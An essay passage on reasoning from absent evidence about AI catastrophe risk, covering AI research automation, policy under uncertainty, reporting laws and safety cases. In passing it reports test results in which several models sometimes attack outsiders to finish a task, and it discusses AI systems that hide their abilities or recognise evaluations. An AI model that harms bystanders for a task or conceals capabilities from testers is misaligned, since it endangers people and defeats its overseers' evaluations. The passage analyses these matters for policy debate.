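Some researchers forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of very capable systems. Critics often reply that there is no good evidence for this. Whether the lack of evidence is a reason to reject the forecast depends on what evidence we should expect to see by now if the forecast were correct.

Although we can't expect to see the catastrophe itself, we can expect to see some of the steps that lead to it, provided the forecaster says what they are. AISI's tests show one such step: several models will sometimes attack outsiders to complete a task. This is some evidence for forecasts that include that step, though it is far from showing that a catastrophe will follow. It is therefore wrong to say that there is no evidence of danger, although there is still no proof.

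Many forecasts of explosive progress rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so speeds up its own development. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) try to test this assumption in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They point out that most tests of it use tasks where success is easy to verify, and they think AI does much worse on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written.

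This is a reasonable argument from ignorance with a limited conclusion. If AI agents could already carry out open-ended research well, some of those papers should have been better. But the results may soon be out of date, so Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trials regularly. AI research could also speed up a great deal through tasks that *are* easy to verify, such as making a training program run faster, in which case the failed papers would be weaker evidence.

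A lack of warning signs is stronger evidence against a gradual catastrophe than against a sudden one. If AI-run cyberattacks were going to grow steadily worse until they disabled a country, we should see smaller attacks first. A system that hid its abilities until it could act decisively would give much less warning, which is a reason to look for such a system in other ways. But forecasters who say that nothing before the disaster could count against their prediction have the same problem as Earl Warren, who gave no date for his "invisible deadline".

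### Should governments wait for better evidence?

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI is improving quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

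A supporter of waiting can point out that it is hard to write a good rule for a danger nobody has observed. A rule can also have drawbacks. Kapoor and colleagues mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they regard as safer than human drivers, and bans on AI-enabled legal advice.

They do not simply favor waiting, however. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and accept that slowing change can provide valuable time to shape its effects, but they object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself. They want tests that could give early warning, and they want society to become more resilient so that it can withstand harms nobody predicted or prevented.

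In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is essential but argue that demanding too much of it before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Harms that are new or hard to measure produce less evidence than familiar ones, and AI companies control much of the information. They also compare calls for more evidence with the arguments that the tobacco industry used in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry used in the 1980s to delay regulation.

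The comparison with tobacco shows that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that it is one here. The comparison is also selective, because the danger of tobacco turned out to be real. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. It dropped the label requirement in 2000, after researchers concluded that the way saccharin caused cancer in rats did not apply to people. The ban would have deprived people with diabetes of a useful product for no good reason.

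The point about who holds the information is much stronger. OpenAI found the Medicare breach, and Anthropic found the false tip, by searching logs that no outsider could have searched. Waiting for evidence is useful only if someone is collecting it. A government that doesn't require companies to look for evidence and report it may wait a long time, whether or not anything is wrong.

Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models, let outsiders assess them, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. This largely avoids the dilemma. A duty to report break-ins is far less burdensome than a ban on a model, so under the precaution rule a much lower probability of harm justifies it. It is also easy to repeal if the reports contain nothing of interest.

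When one bill requires both precautions and reporting, a veto blocks both. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He objected in part that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do. But it would also have made developers report safety incidents within 72 hours, which would have supplied some of the missing evidence. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law that requires developers to report certain critical incidents, normally within 15 days.

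Reporting rules would not be enough if a catastrophe could arrive with little warning, because the first informative report might come too late. Someone who thinks this is likely has a reason to support stronger measures now, but they need to give evidence for that belief and can't rely on the fact that nobody has ruled it out.

### "Nobody has proved it safe"

Someone could also argue from ignorance that AI must be dangerous, because nobody has proved that it is safe. This argument assumes that if AI were safe, someone would have proved it by now.

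The premise that a safe system would have been proved safe is false for most AI systems, because a company can't prove even a safe model harmless. The same is true of many things people use without worry. For example, nobody has proved that a new spreadsheet program will never contribute to a disaster.

A failed attempt to show that a system is safe can be better evidence. Suppose we think a model is 50% likely to be safe, and a competent team tries to build a safety case for it. The team has a 60% chance of satisfying independent reviewers if the model is safe, and a 10% chance if it is dangerous. If the team fails, the probability that the model is safe falls from 50% to 31%. But if the team would almost certainly have failed either way, or if nobody has tried, the lack of a safety case should change our estimate little or not at all.

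People who point to a lack of proof are often making a recommendation rather than a factual claim. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Someone can sign this without being certain that superintelligence would be dangerous. They are saying that its developers should bear the burden of proof, and the case for that depends on how bad a mistake would be and what would be lost under a ban.

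Opus 5.5's clean record in AISI's scenarios is weaker evidence of safety because the model may have known it was being tested. That doesn't make the record evidence of deception, since a well-behaved model might also recognise a test, say so, and go on behaving well. If AISI's researchers grew more suspicious each time the model declined to attack, they would need to explain what a trustworthy model would have done differently.
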